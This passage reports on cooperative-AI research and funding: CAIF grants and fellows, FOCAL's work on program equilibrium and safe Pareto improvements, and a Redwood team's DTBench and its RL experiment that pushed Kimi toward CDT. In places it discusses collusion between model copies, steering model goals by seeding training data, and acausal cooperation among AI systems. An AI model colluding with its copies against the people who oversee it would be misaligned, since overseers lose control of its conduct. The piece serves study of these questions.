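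The claim about s-risks also fits the grants, since most of them would suit any funder interested in cooperation. Taylor's and Hatz's projects are closest to CLR's concerns. Taylor proposed to test whether many examples of spiteful behavior in a model's training data make it more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning. An agent that values harm to others might carry out threats that a merely selfish agent would consider too harmful to itself. Taylor's question is about how training affects a model's goals, so an answer would be useful whichever decision theory the model follows.

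The published dollar grants total about a fifth of the $15 million commitment. CAIF also pays for staff, events, summer schools and fellowships, so decision theory's share of its whole budget could be higher or lower than its share of the grants.

### Fellows and mentors

In January 2025 CAIF chose its first doctoral fellows, 16 of 177 applicants. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes their interests. Nathaniel Sauerberg, at the University of Texas at Austin, studies how dealings between advanced AI systems could differ from those between people or companies, and how to use the differences to improve outcomes. He had been a CLR summer fellow and a visitor at FOCAL, and CLR's fund had paid him to work on safe Pareto improvements. Two other fellows, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, were doctoral students in Conitzer's lab.

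These three, almost a fifth of the group, came from places where researchers study program games and related problems. Tewolde and Berker, however, describe their interests more broadly, as game theory and cooperation. Four others had links to CHAI or to Stuart Russell and worked on subjects such as preference learning and assistance, which are closer to CHAI's founding aims than to program equilibrium. Another fellow, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at CAIF. Outside experts helped assess the applications, but CAIF's choice of its own employee raises an obvious conflict of interest.

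Applications rose to 240 for the next group, and CAIF picked 14. One of them, Matīss Apinis, a master's student at the University of Latvia, works directly on the subject of the forum debates. He has developed tests of how language models handle Newcomb-like problems and uncertainty about their own place in the world, according to CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. He also wants to know whether AI systems cooperate acausally and whether they can do so safely.

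Apinis tests both what models can do and what they are inclined to do. A model might correctly explain that CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still take one when it has to choose. Philosophers don't need to know which choice a given model makes to argue about which is right, but anyone who deploys thousands of copies of a model has a practical reason to find out, because the copies may well interact with one another.

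Most of the other 2026 fellows study subjects such as collusion, group deliberation and large populations of agents. Each fellow gets money for conferences and computing. Those CAIF ranked in the top 1% of applicants can also receive up to $40,000 a year toward living expenses for up to three years. Established doctoral students may already have a salary, so many fellows may value the contacts as much as the money.

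CAIF also supports people through other organizations' programs. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a track at PIBBSS, a fellowship that compares intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems. It also describes $34,147 for two scholars at MATS, a mentoring program in AI safety. One scholar measured how much power language model agents have over their surroundings. The other, Zora Che, studied how accurately models judge their own knowledge, and also joined the first group of doctoral fellows.

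The PIBBSS fellow was Aron Vallinder, who co-wrote the paper on uncertainty between CDT and EDT that CLR's fund had cited when it supported Treutlein. With CAIF's support, he studied how norms of cooperation evolve in populations of language model agents. He had moved from decision theory to a machine learning question, much as Leike and Krakovna had after MIRI's workshops.

### The 2026 fund and a new chief executive

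On June 11, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) opened a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, Google DeepMind, and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The fund is more than three times the total of CAIF's published dollar grants up to July 2025, but the partners share it and Schmidt Sciences runs the application process.

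The fund supports research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. Its four priorities are realistic test environments, the behavior of large networks of agents, the infrastructure that agents use to deal with one another, and ways to monitor and control them. None of these is decision theory, but the third comes closest because it includes the protocols agents use to establish their identity and make commitments. A researcher on program equilibrium could reasonably apply under that priority with a proposal on how agents can verify each other's promises.

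The Cooperative AI Foundation's full call, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, cites Clifton's agenda for CLR and a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld among the earlier research it builds on. It also draws on an ARIA program that aims to let AI agents make secure contracts without an intermediary, something similar to what program equilibrium already offers in theory. But a citation in a long list shows only that the organizers knew the work, and the applicants will decide how much of it they use.

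Applications closed in early August, and the organizers expected to announce awards in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* listed no awards as of October 26, 2026.

In the spring of 2026, CAIF advertised for its first chief executive to lead it through the next five years, because AI had advanced much faster than it had expected in 2021. In the job notice, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), CAIF warned that its research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI "may need to evolve". It also asked the new head to find a wider range of funders. On September 8, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would take the job in October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, where she had worked on strategy as it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, and had earlier worked in policy, technology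 and economic development.

A wider range of funders would make CAIF less dependent on Macroscopic Ventures, whose legal purpose still includes decision theory. Schmidt Sciences, Google and ARIA have supported a program about the practical risks of interacting agents. Researchers who want money from these funders for decision theory will probably have to show how it helps with those risks.

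## The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon

Caspar Oesterheld wrote about decision theory as part of the circle around CLR before starting a doctorate at Duke University in 2018. His supervisor, Vincent Conitzer, held a named chair in computer science there and was also a professor of economics and philosophy. CAIF gave its first major grant to the lab that the two later built.

Conitzer had won the Computers and Thought Award, a leading prize for young AI researchers, in 2011. Most of his work concerned the mathematics of auctions, voting and security, but he had also published on the dispute between CDT and EDT before Oesterheld arrived.

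### What Conitzer had already written

In 2015 Conitzer published three papers in philosophy journals on the Sleeping Beauty problem and related puzzles. In the standard version, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. Some say 1/2, because she has learned nothing she didn't expect, and others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

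One way to settle the matter is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but which together guarantee a loss. In 2010 Rachael Briggs, whom the Singularity Institute later commissioned to write about timeless decision theory, gave a proof that a follower of EDT who answers 1/2 is safe from Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, noticed that the proof assumes every awakening looks the same to Beauty.

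In his variant she wakes on both days, in rooms of different colors. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite". If she buys every ticket, she always loses 2:

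| Second coin | Ticket bought before the experiment | Tickets bought in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Everyone should buy the early ticket, which is worth 21 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. The second coin has landed "opposite" with probability 2/3, so a follower of CDT values the new ticket at 22 and refuses to pay 24. A follower of EDT reasons that if she buys in the white room, she surely buys in the black room too. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she buys. Her mistake is to overlook the case in which the rooms are black and grey, where buying in the black room loses money. Waking in a white room has ruled that case out.

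In 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer published a matching argument against CDT, "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists", in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She leaves at most one box empty, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, at least one box seems to have at least a 50% chance of holding $3. A follower of CDT values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But that box is empty 75% of the time, so the buyer pays $1 for something worth $0.75 on average. Oxford University Press put the paper on its "Best of Philosophy" list for 2021.

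Conitzer had published arguments against both theories before anyone funded the lab. He had also worked on commitment in games for years, and had written a 2017 paper on it with his student Yuan Deng. In September 2018 he began a three-year project on designing the preferences, beliefs and identities of AI systems, with about $400,000 from the National Science Foundation. In his slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, he presents a 2019 paper on that subject as an early statement of the ideas behind the lab. The lab's funders were therefore supporting an interest Conitzer already had, although Oesterheld may well have steered him toward program equilibrium.

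### The money and the move

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) started with two grants in January 2022. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss nonprofit behind CAIF, gave about $3 million, and CAIF gave about $500,000. According to Conitzer's CV, the grants were for three to five years, which works out to a combined $700,000 to $1.2 million a year. The National Science Foundation project had provided about $133,000 a year.

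After more than 15 years at Duke, Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he had earned his doctorate in 2006. Carnegie Mellon's page *Vincent Conitzer* also lists courtesy appointments in machine learning, philosophy and the business school, and a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Oesterheld moved with him and became the lab's assistant director. Emery Cooper, who had helped lead CLR's research, joined them.

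The Cooperative AI Foundation advertised a postdoc position at the lab and encouraged people seeking a doctorate to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. Donors could therefore pay for places, but the university still had to admit the students. Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, who later became CAIF doctoral fellows, both studied there. In spring 2025 the lab offered a course called Foundations of Cooperative AI, which it describes on its home page as a bit broader than its own research.

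Conitzer's role at CAIF involved a conflict of interest. According to his CV, he became the foundation's first core adviser in 2021, so he was already advising it when its grant to his lab began.

Conitzer and Oesterheld set out the lab's research agenda in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* at the 2023 AAAI conference. They argue that game theory will provide the tools for analyzing how AI systems interact, but that these systems differ in some ways from the agents game theorists usually study. Conitzer's slides illustrate the danger of such interactions with two self-driving cars. The first asks whether the second's passenger would take over and pull aside if it followed too closely. It treats the evasive reply as a yes and demands that the second car move aside, and the second car accuses it of bluffing. In a 2023 talk, also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer calls such cases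 "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". The lab hopes that the differences between AI systems and people, such as AI systems' readable code, can also help prevent them.

### A program that simulates its opponent

The lab's work on program equilibrium builds on a paper that predates the lab. In *Robust program equilibrium*, published in *Theory and Decision*, Oesterheld (2018) looked for a program that could cooperate with differently written programs without having to prove theorems about them.

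The obvious approach is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, which gives the opponent every reason to cooperate. But two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's solution is a program that follows two rules:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy its move.

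The payoffs are the same as before: each player either takes 1 or gives the other player 3. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* against this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and each time it does, the opponent gets 3. The opponent also gets 1 whenever it defects, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Its average payoff is therefore

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + *q*(2 − 3ε).

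If ε is less than 2/3, the expression 2 − 3ε is positive, so the opponent's payoff rises the more often it cooperates. Its best reply is to cooperate every time, for a payoff of 3. If ε is greater than 2/3, the program cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent does better by defecting.

| ε | Opponent never cooperates | Opponent cooperates half the time | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
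| 0.05 | 1.15 | 2.075 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 |

Two copies of the program still simulate each other, but now each run stops with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, a player's program takes 20 runs on average (1/0.05), including the original. It finishes within 14 runs about half the time and needs more than 100 about 0.6% of the time. The probability that it runs forever is zero. The last run cooperates, and every run above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate and each gets 3.

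With a lower ε, the program loses less to a defector but needs more computing. At ε = 0.05, it gets 0.95 on average against an opponent that always defects, and the opponent gets 1.15. At ε = 0.001, their payoffs would be almost equal, but two copies of the program would need 1,000 runs each on average. In an interview with Oesterheld, Filan objected that most of these runs are wasteful, whereas programs that rely on Löb's theorem need to find only one proof. Oesterheld largely agreed and suggested that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could recognize the pattern and skip to the answer.

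The program does in a single game what tit for tat does in a repeated one. Other strategies that consider only the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way, and each resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with some programs that search for proofs. Suppose the opponent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program will too". Oesterheld's program either cooperates at once or copies the opponent, so the statement is true and easy to prove. The opponent finds the proof, and both programs cooperate. Two programmers could therefore choose quite different methods and their programs could still cooperate, which would be impossible with Tennenholtz's exact-text program.

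But like FairBot, the program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates. Filan thought this was sad, since much of the world consists of things that don't respond to us, such as water bottles. Oesterheld replied that a program from someone who knows the field might only look unconditional. Its author could have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that checks how you treat such a program. If you defect against the unconditional cooperator, you lose when you meet the one that checks. But in tournaments, where many entrants don't think that far ahead, Oesterheld said he would mostly try to exploit the naive programs.

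### More than one simulation

The 2018 program is practical only if each run starts no more than about one simulation. In a game with three players, it would have to simulate both opponents. At ε = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 simulations on average, so there would be more than 600 at the tenth level. The same difficulty rules out strategies that need a longer memory, such as grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection.

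In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by coordinating when the simulations stop. Every program receives the same long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program stops and makes its opening move. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. Because they all read the same list, they all stop at the same number. To determine what the others did two steps earlier, a program deletes two numbers instead of one. The programs are in effect simulating a repeated game, and the random list determines which round counts.

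With a shared list, these programs can achieve the same wide range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's punishing programs. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

The result requires a lot of coordination. The comparison with a repeated game holds exactly only if the players use the same list and the same ε, though the programs still finish if their values of ε differ slightly. The players also have to punish anyone who makes private random choices. Oesterheld acknowledged that this could be awkward if, for example, a player had to choose a password during the game.

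The programs achieve less without a shared list of random numbers. Suppose Alice cheats 10% of the time, and stopping her requires both of the other players to punish her at once. If each simulates her once with separate random numbers, each catches her 10% of the time, but both catch her only 1% of the time. Real programs can run more simulations, but a clever cheat can still exploit differences between their results. One player may punish Alice while the other, whose simulation showed no cheating, keeps cooperating. The paper, which appeared at AAAI in 2025, uses more complicated formulas to describe the possible outcomes without a shared list and leaves some cases open.

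### Agreeing without knowing what would have happened

Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they permit bad outcomes as well as good ones. A player could submit a program that cooperates only 60% of the time and punishes anyone who doesn't cooperate 100% of the time. That player gets 3.4 on average and the other gets 1.8, which is still more than the 1 from mutual defection. With so many possible equilibria, the players may aim for different ones and all do badly.

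Safe Pareto improvements can help players who disagree about what will happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced them at the 2021 conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). In the original version, people who send AI agents to play a game change the payoffs their agents pursue. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an easier-to-follow example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

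Two drivers, Player 1 and Player 2, play Chicken. If both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession.

The players could agree on a fair split of the 8, with 4 for each. But if both expect the other to swerve, both expect to get 5, so neither accepts. They can instead agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same moment. A binding agreement then settles what they actually do:

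| Written choices (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

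Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, and no player does worse in any row. This rescaling doesn't change the strategic problem. For instance, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6. If the players write down whatever they would have done on the road, both can accept the agreement without saying what they expect. The agreement can't remove the crash, because if daring carried no risk, both players would dare more often and the argument that nobody loses would fail.

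The approach assumes that people or AI systems will play the two games in the same way. That is reasonable for ideal players who care only about average payoffs, but a real agent might become bolder if it loses only 2 in a crash instead of 9. The players must also choose among the possible improvements, which may favor different people. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this bargaining harder, although it also makes improvements much more common. They tested the methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and the new versions worked substantially more often than the older ones.

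They also describe how players can profit from an outsider's beliefs. For example, in ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, the two payoffs add up to 6 unless the players crash and lose 18 between them. The players promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they swerve but pay 24 to whoever holds a certain ticket, which leaves them at −9 each. An outsider who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 thinks the ticket will pay out once in 36 games on average, and so values it at 24/36, or about 0.67. The players sell the ticket beforehand and split the price. If the outsider is right and pays full value, the players' joint average payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game can give them.

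Other researchers have worked on safe Pareto improvements, but most belong to the same network. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, extends the idea to program games. The programs first compute what they would do by default and, if the result would be wasteful for both, switch to a better one. All three authors have worked at CLR, and the CLR Fund supported Sauerberg and Oesterheld. Sauerberg and Oesterheld list earlier papers on the subject by six people, of whom only Conitzer has no such connection.

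The idea also has roots outside the university. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a later paper on the subject, cites Clifton's agenda and a 2017 web essay by Tobias Baumann on "surrogate goals". Baumann proposed giving an AI system an extra, harmless goal, so that anyone who threatens the system would target that goal instead of something its owner values. A safe Pareto improvement can work in much the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the idea a general definition and theorems that referees could check.

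### Partial information and limited reasoning

Program games assume that each player can read the other's entire code, which companies may not want to reveal. *Similarity-based Cooperation* (NeurIPS 2023), which Oesterheld wrote with Treutlein, Conitzer and others, studies how much the players can achieve if each sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are.

Suppose each player submits the rule "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1, and otherwise defect". Two players with this rule see a difference of zero, cooperate and get 3 each. If one switches to a program that always defects, the difference rises above 0.1, the opponent defects too, and the player who switched gets only 1. The paper proves that this signal can be enough for cooperation and shows in experiments that machine learning systems can learn to cooperate this way. The signal can also rule out some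 bad equilibria, which is an advantage over full access to the code. But the result depends on how the difference is measured, because a program that can defect while still appearing similar can exploit the others.

Language models are a natural application. Two companies may use the same model with different instructions, and each may know the other's instructions but be unable to interpret the model's billions of parameters. Oesterheld sees this as a program game with partial information.

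*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* is the closest of the lab's papers to MIRI's agenda, and its coauthor Abram Demski worked at MIRI. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer ask how an agent should choose when it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, it may have to bet on a distant digit of π or face an opponent that predicts its choices. Standard theories assume that the agent can do all the relevant mathematics, which leads to contradictions if its environment contains a description of the agent.

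Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many simple hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. It keeps testing all of them and follows those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts $990,000 is right on average. One that recommends both boxes and predicts $1,001,000 is almost never right, so the agent learns to take one box. The theory offers little guidance on a decision that an agent faces only once. The paper appeared in 2023 at TARK, the conference on rationality and knowledge that had published a short version of logical induction six years earlier.

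### Who paid for the papers

Some of this research predates the lab's founding grants. *Robust program equilibrium* appeared in 2018, and the first paper on safe Pareto improvements and the argument against CDT both appeared in 2021. Oesterheld also had other funding. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, he acknowledges a doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute for research on existential risk from AI, and the National Science Foundation and CLR's fund had supported him earlier. It is therefore hard to say how much of his work depended on the lab's $3.5 million. The money probably mattered more for hiring people such as Cooper and for giving a group of students a common subject.

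### What the university added

Conitzer brought his reputation and access to audiences that Oesterheld could hardly have reached from a small charity in London. Between October 2021 and July 2022, Conitzer gave the same talk, on AI agents that don't resemble people, nine times. Five of the talks were for groups concerned with AI safety or cooperative AI, including CHAI. The other four were at a conference on security games and at Toronto, Virginia and Duke Kunshan University.

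The university setting also made it easier to find coauthors. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer published a paper on learning in symmetric teams with Scott Emmons, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. It appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which accepted 22% of submissions that year. AAMAS had accepted 25% in the year it took the paper on safe Pareto improvements. Reviewers at these conferences did not have to care about acausal cooperation or worst-case risks, so their approval is better evidence of quality than a grant from CLR or CAIF.

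Students extended the work in directions that other game theorists recognize. Vincent Conitzer's dblp page lists two AAAI 2025 papers, one with Berker as first author and one with Tewolde. Readers can use both without having an opinion on Newcomb's problem. Berker's paper is about the value of memory in games, a question related to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Tewolde's, with Oesterheld among the coauthors, is about equilibria in which players in equivalent positions act alike, as copies of a program would.

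Philosophers and forum writers had asked what an agent should do when others can predict it. Most of the lab's papers are instead written from the point of view of a person outside the game who chooses which program to submit. Oesterheld told Filan that this makes the question less philosophical, because the person can follow ordinary game theory while the program just executes its code. He also said that the connection between the two points of view isn't fully settled and that the philosophical side still interests him very much.

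When Oesterheld and his coauthors presented their work on simulation at AAAI, a game theorist at their poster found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. A Nash equilibrium has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether a pair of programs meets it. There is no comparable definition of when one program equilibrium is more robust than another. Oesterheld, who had used the word in the title of his 2018 paper, conceded the point. He said that many people find the intuition compelling and that one can give concrete arguments for it.

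Robustness is hard to define. It isn't enough to require that a program respond only to what its opponent does and not to how it is written, because Tennenholtz's program and a reworded version of it do behave differently, since each cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against the other. Cooper and colleagues made some progress by defining a class of programs that only run their opponents, and that may only run them against other programs of the same class. The second restriction prevents a program from testing its opponent against something that compares texts. But the definition doesn't measure how well an equilibrium survives small changes. It also remains unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. MIRI's researchers and forum readers had discussed robust cooperation for years, relying largely on examples, so the objection shows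 one benefit of presenting the work to specialists who didn't already share the intuition.

### The lab in 2026

The founding grants last at most five years from January 2022, so they end by around the start of 2027. CAIF's published grants have since moved toward machine learning, and its new partners are mainly interested in practical risks. To continue its more abstract research, the lab may have to rely on the Swiss nonprofit, now called Macroscopic Ventures, or on ordinary academic funders such as the National Science Foundation.

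Oesterheld was still a doctoral student and the lab's assistant director in February 2026, and his November paper with Sauerberg lists Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation. Sauerberg, who had visited the lab, is at the University of Texas at Austin, so research on safe Pareto improvements is now based at two universities. The older students on Conitzer's CV include professors at several universities, but most of them worked on voting, auctions or security and graduated before the lab existed. It is too early to tell whether students who trained at FOCAL will take program equilibrium to other departments. A team that moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has already taken some of the lab's work on decision theory outside the university.

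## A decision theory team that moved from the university to a nonprofit

The team began with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Chi Nguyen, who had managed CLR's summer fellowship and worked for the Polaris Research Institute in Berkeley. They called their subject acausal safety, because they wanted AI systems to behave well toward agents the systems cannot communicate with.

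### The appeal and the move

The three asked for donations on Manifund, a website where people can fund projects publicly. The appeal probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025, because it describes a 2024 benchmark as recent. Redwood Research would host the work. The money would cover at least Cooper's salary, plus computing, travel and possibly retreats.

The team planned to study how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, look for ways to improve that reasoning, and persuade AI companies to use them. It also hoped to write examples of good reasoning and get them into models' training data, which would not require any company's agreement.

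About six months after Manifund approved the project, Nguyen reported that the team had not yet drawn on the money, but that having it had made them more willing to move everyone to the San Francisco Bay Area. By August 12, 2026, all three gave Redwood as their affiliation, as did a fourth member, Alex Kastner.

Oesterheld's own move is harder to date. Filan introduced him as a doctoral student in the interview published on February 18, 2026, but may have recorded it earlier. *Caspar Oesterheld*, an undated profile from the mentoring program MATS, lists a completed doctorate and the job at Redwood. His November paper with Sauerberg still gives his affiliation as Carnegie Mellon, perhaps because he did the work there.

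### Why models might drift toward CDT

The team argued that AI systems that follow CDT would be easier to exploit and worse at cooperating. It gave several reasons why models might come to favor CDT without anyone intending it. AI systems that learn by trial and error in games with other agents usually end up behaving as CDT recommends. Traditional game theory assumes CDT, and many philosophers accept it, although the team conceded that the philosophers' acceptance might be a legitimate reason. AI companies might also deliberately train models toward CDT to make them easier to control, presumably because copies that follow CDT are less likely to collude.

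The team also thought an early leaning toward CDT could be hard to undo. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its own code at noon. If the predictor examines the code in the afternoon, the agent will arrange to take one box, because the rewrite affects the prediction. If the predictor examined the code in the morning, the rewrite can't affect the prediction, so the agent will arrange to take both boxes. However intelligent the agent is, it has no reason by its own standards to give up causal reasoning altogether.

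Early language models might also shape people's opinions about decision theory for a long time, because most people know little about the subject and can talk to a model much more easily than to an expert.

The team acknowledged that the same argument applies to other decision theories. The argument is therefore also a reason to be careful about training models toward EDT. The team said it wanted people and AI systems to reflect properly before settling on any theory, but it also planned to supply training text that expressed its own idea of good reasoning. It would be difficult to show that such text had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

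### A funder's doubts and the Good Ventures limit

Thomas Larsen, who had a Manifund budget to give away, supported the project because people he trusted all spoke well of the team. But he thought the subject was so difficult that the team might well make no progress, and that any progress might not be good for the world. Others in the field shared some of this concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade. CLR's staff summarized the manual for their collaborators.

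Larsen also thought the team had few other sources of funding. He first wrote that Open Philanthropy did not fund this type of work, then clarified that Good Ventures, the main source of the money Open Philanthropy directs, would not fund it. Open Philanthropy might still recommend it to other donors, but he said this left much less funding available in practice. He cited no statement from either organization, so this is only one funder's understanding of the policy. Months later he found that fewer people had donated than he expected, and he gave the project the rest of his budget.

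### A test of decision theory for language models

The team's benchmark, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what CDT recommends in a given situation. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A model can do well on the first group whichever theory its answers to the second group favor.

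Random guessing gets 40% of the first part right, so a score of 70% is only halfway between guessing and perfection. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98%. In their appeal, the team had called AI systems bad at decision theory and expected them to stay relatively bad at it. In less than two years, the test had become almost too easy for the best models.

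More capable models also tend to lean further toward EDT. Oesterheld and his coauthors found this first, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The team later found that the pattern was much stronger among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's, but did not know why.

Functional decision theory gives the same answer as EDT to most of the questions, so "EDT" is a loose label here. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. In her view, the two theories agreed on 13 of them, so the model was mostly departing from both. She set aside 16 others that also test something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That answer counts as favoring CDT, but it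 may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

A model's stated opinions may also differ from its choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. Each figure comes from only ten runs. Some models cooperated more even when the similarity score was random noise, so they had not necessarily reasoned well about similarity.

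Kundu and colleagues also worked out when similarity should matter. Suppose that if you change your move, the other player makes the same change with probability *b*. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection gives you 1, and switching to cooperation gives you 3*b* on average. Mutual cooperation gives you 3, and switching to defection gives you *b* + 4(1 − *b*), or 4 − 3*b*, on average. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if *b* is at least 1/3, and mutual defection if *b* is at most 1/3. When *b* is 0, this stability test is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium.

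### Training a model to prefer CDT

In 2024 Oesterheld and his coauthors asked whether training a model in Newcomb-like situations would change its opinions about decision theory in general. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from summer 2026, describes an experiment in which it did. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on stories in which it plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1.

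The model answered each story 16 times, and the experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Suppose half the answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average, so the model learns to defect, even though all 16 answers would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated. Bell and colleagues had proved a similar result for simpler learners.

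After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi also called it irrational to cooperate with a twin in 18 of 20 attempts, which it had never done before training.

The experiment shows that the drift the team feared is possible, but not that it is happening in commercial models. The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they thought other training might easily override it. When they asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was right, each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. The leading models' stated views have so far moved away from CDT.

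### From decision theory to judging arguments

By the time of Nguyen's update, the team's main project had shifted from decision theory itself to making AI assistants better at what the team calls conceptual reasoning. This is reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof but on which people can make progress by arguing. The team expected AI assistants to help with much of its research on acausal interactions, which depends on such reasoning, and wanted them to be good at it as early as possible. Nguyen also expected better conceptual reasoning to help with other AI safety work, and said that Anthropic was already very interested.

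Nobody can grade a model on whether it has the right view of free will, so for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had people rate arguments instead of conclusions. One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

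One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic objects that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters scored this objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly scored the first objection at 0.9.

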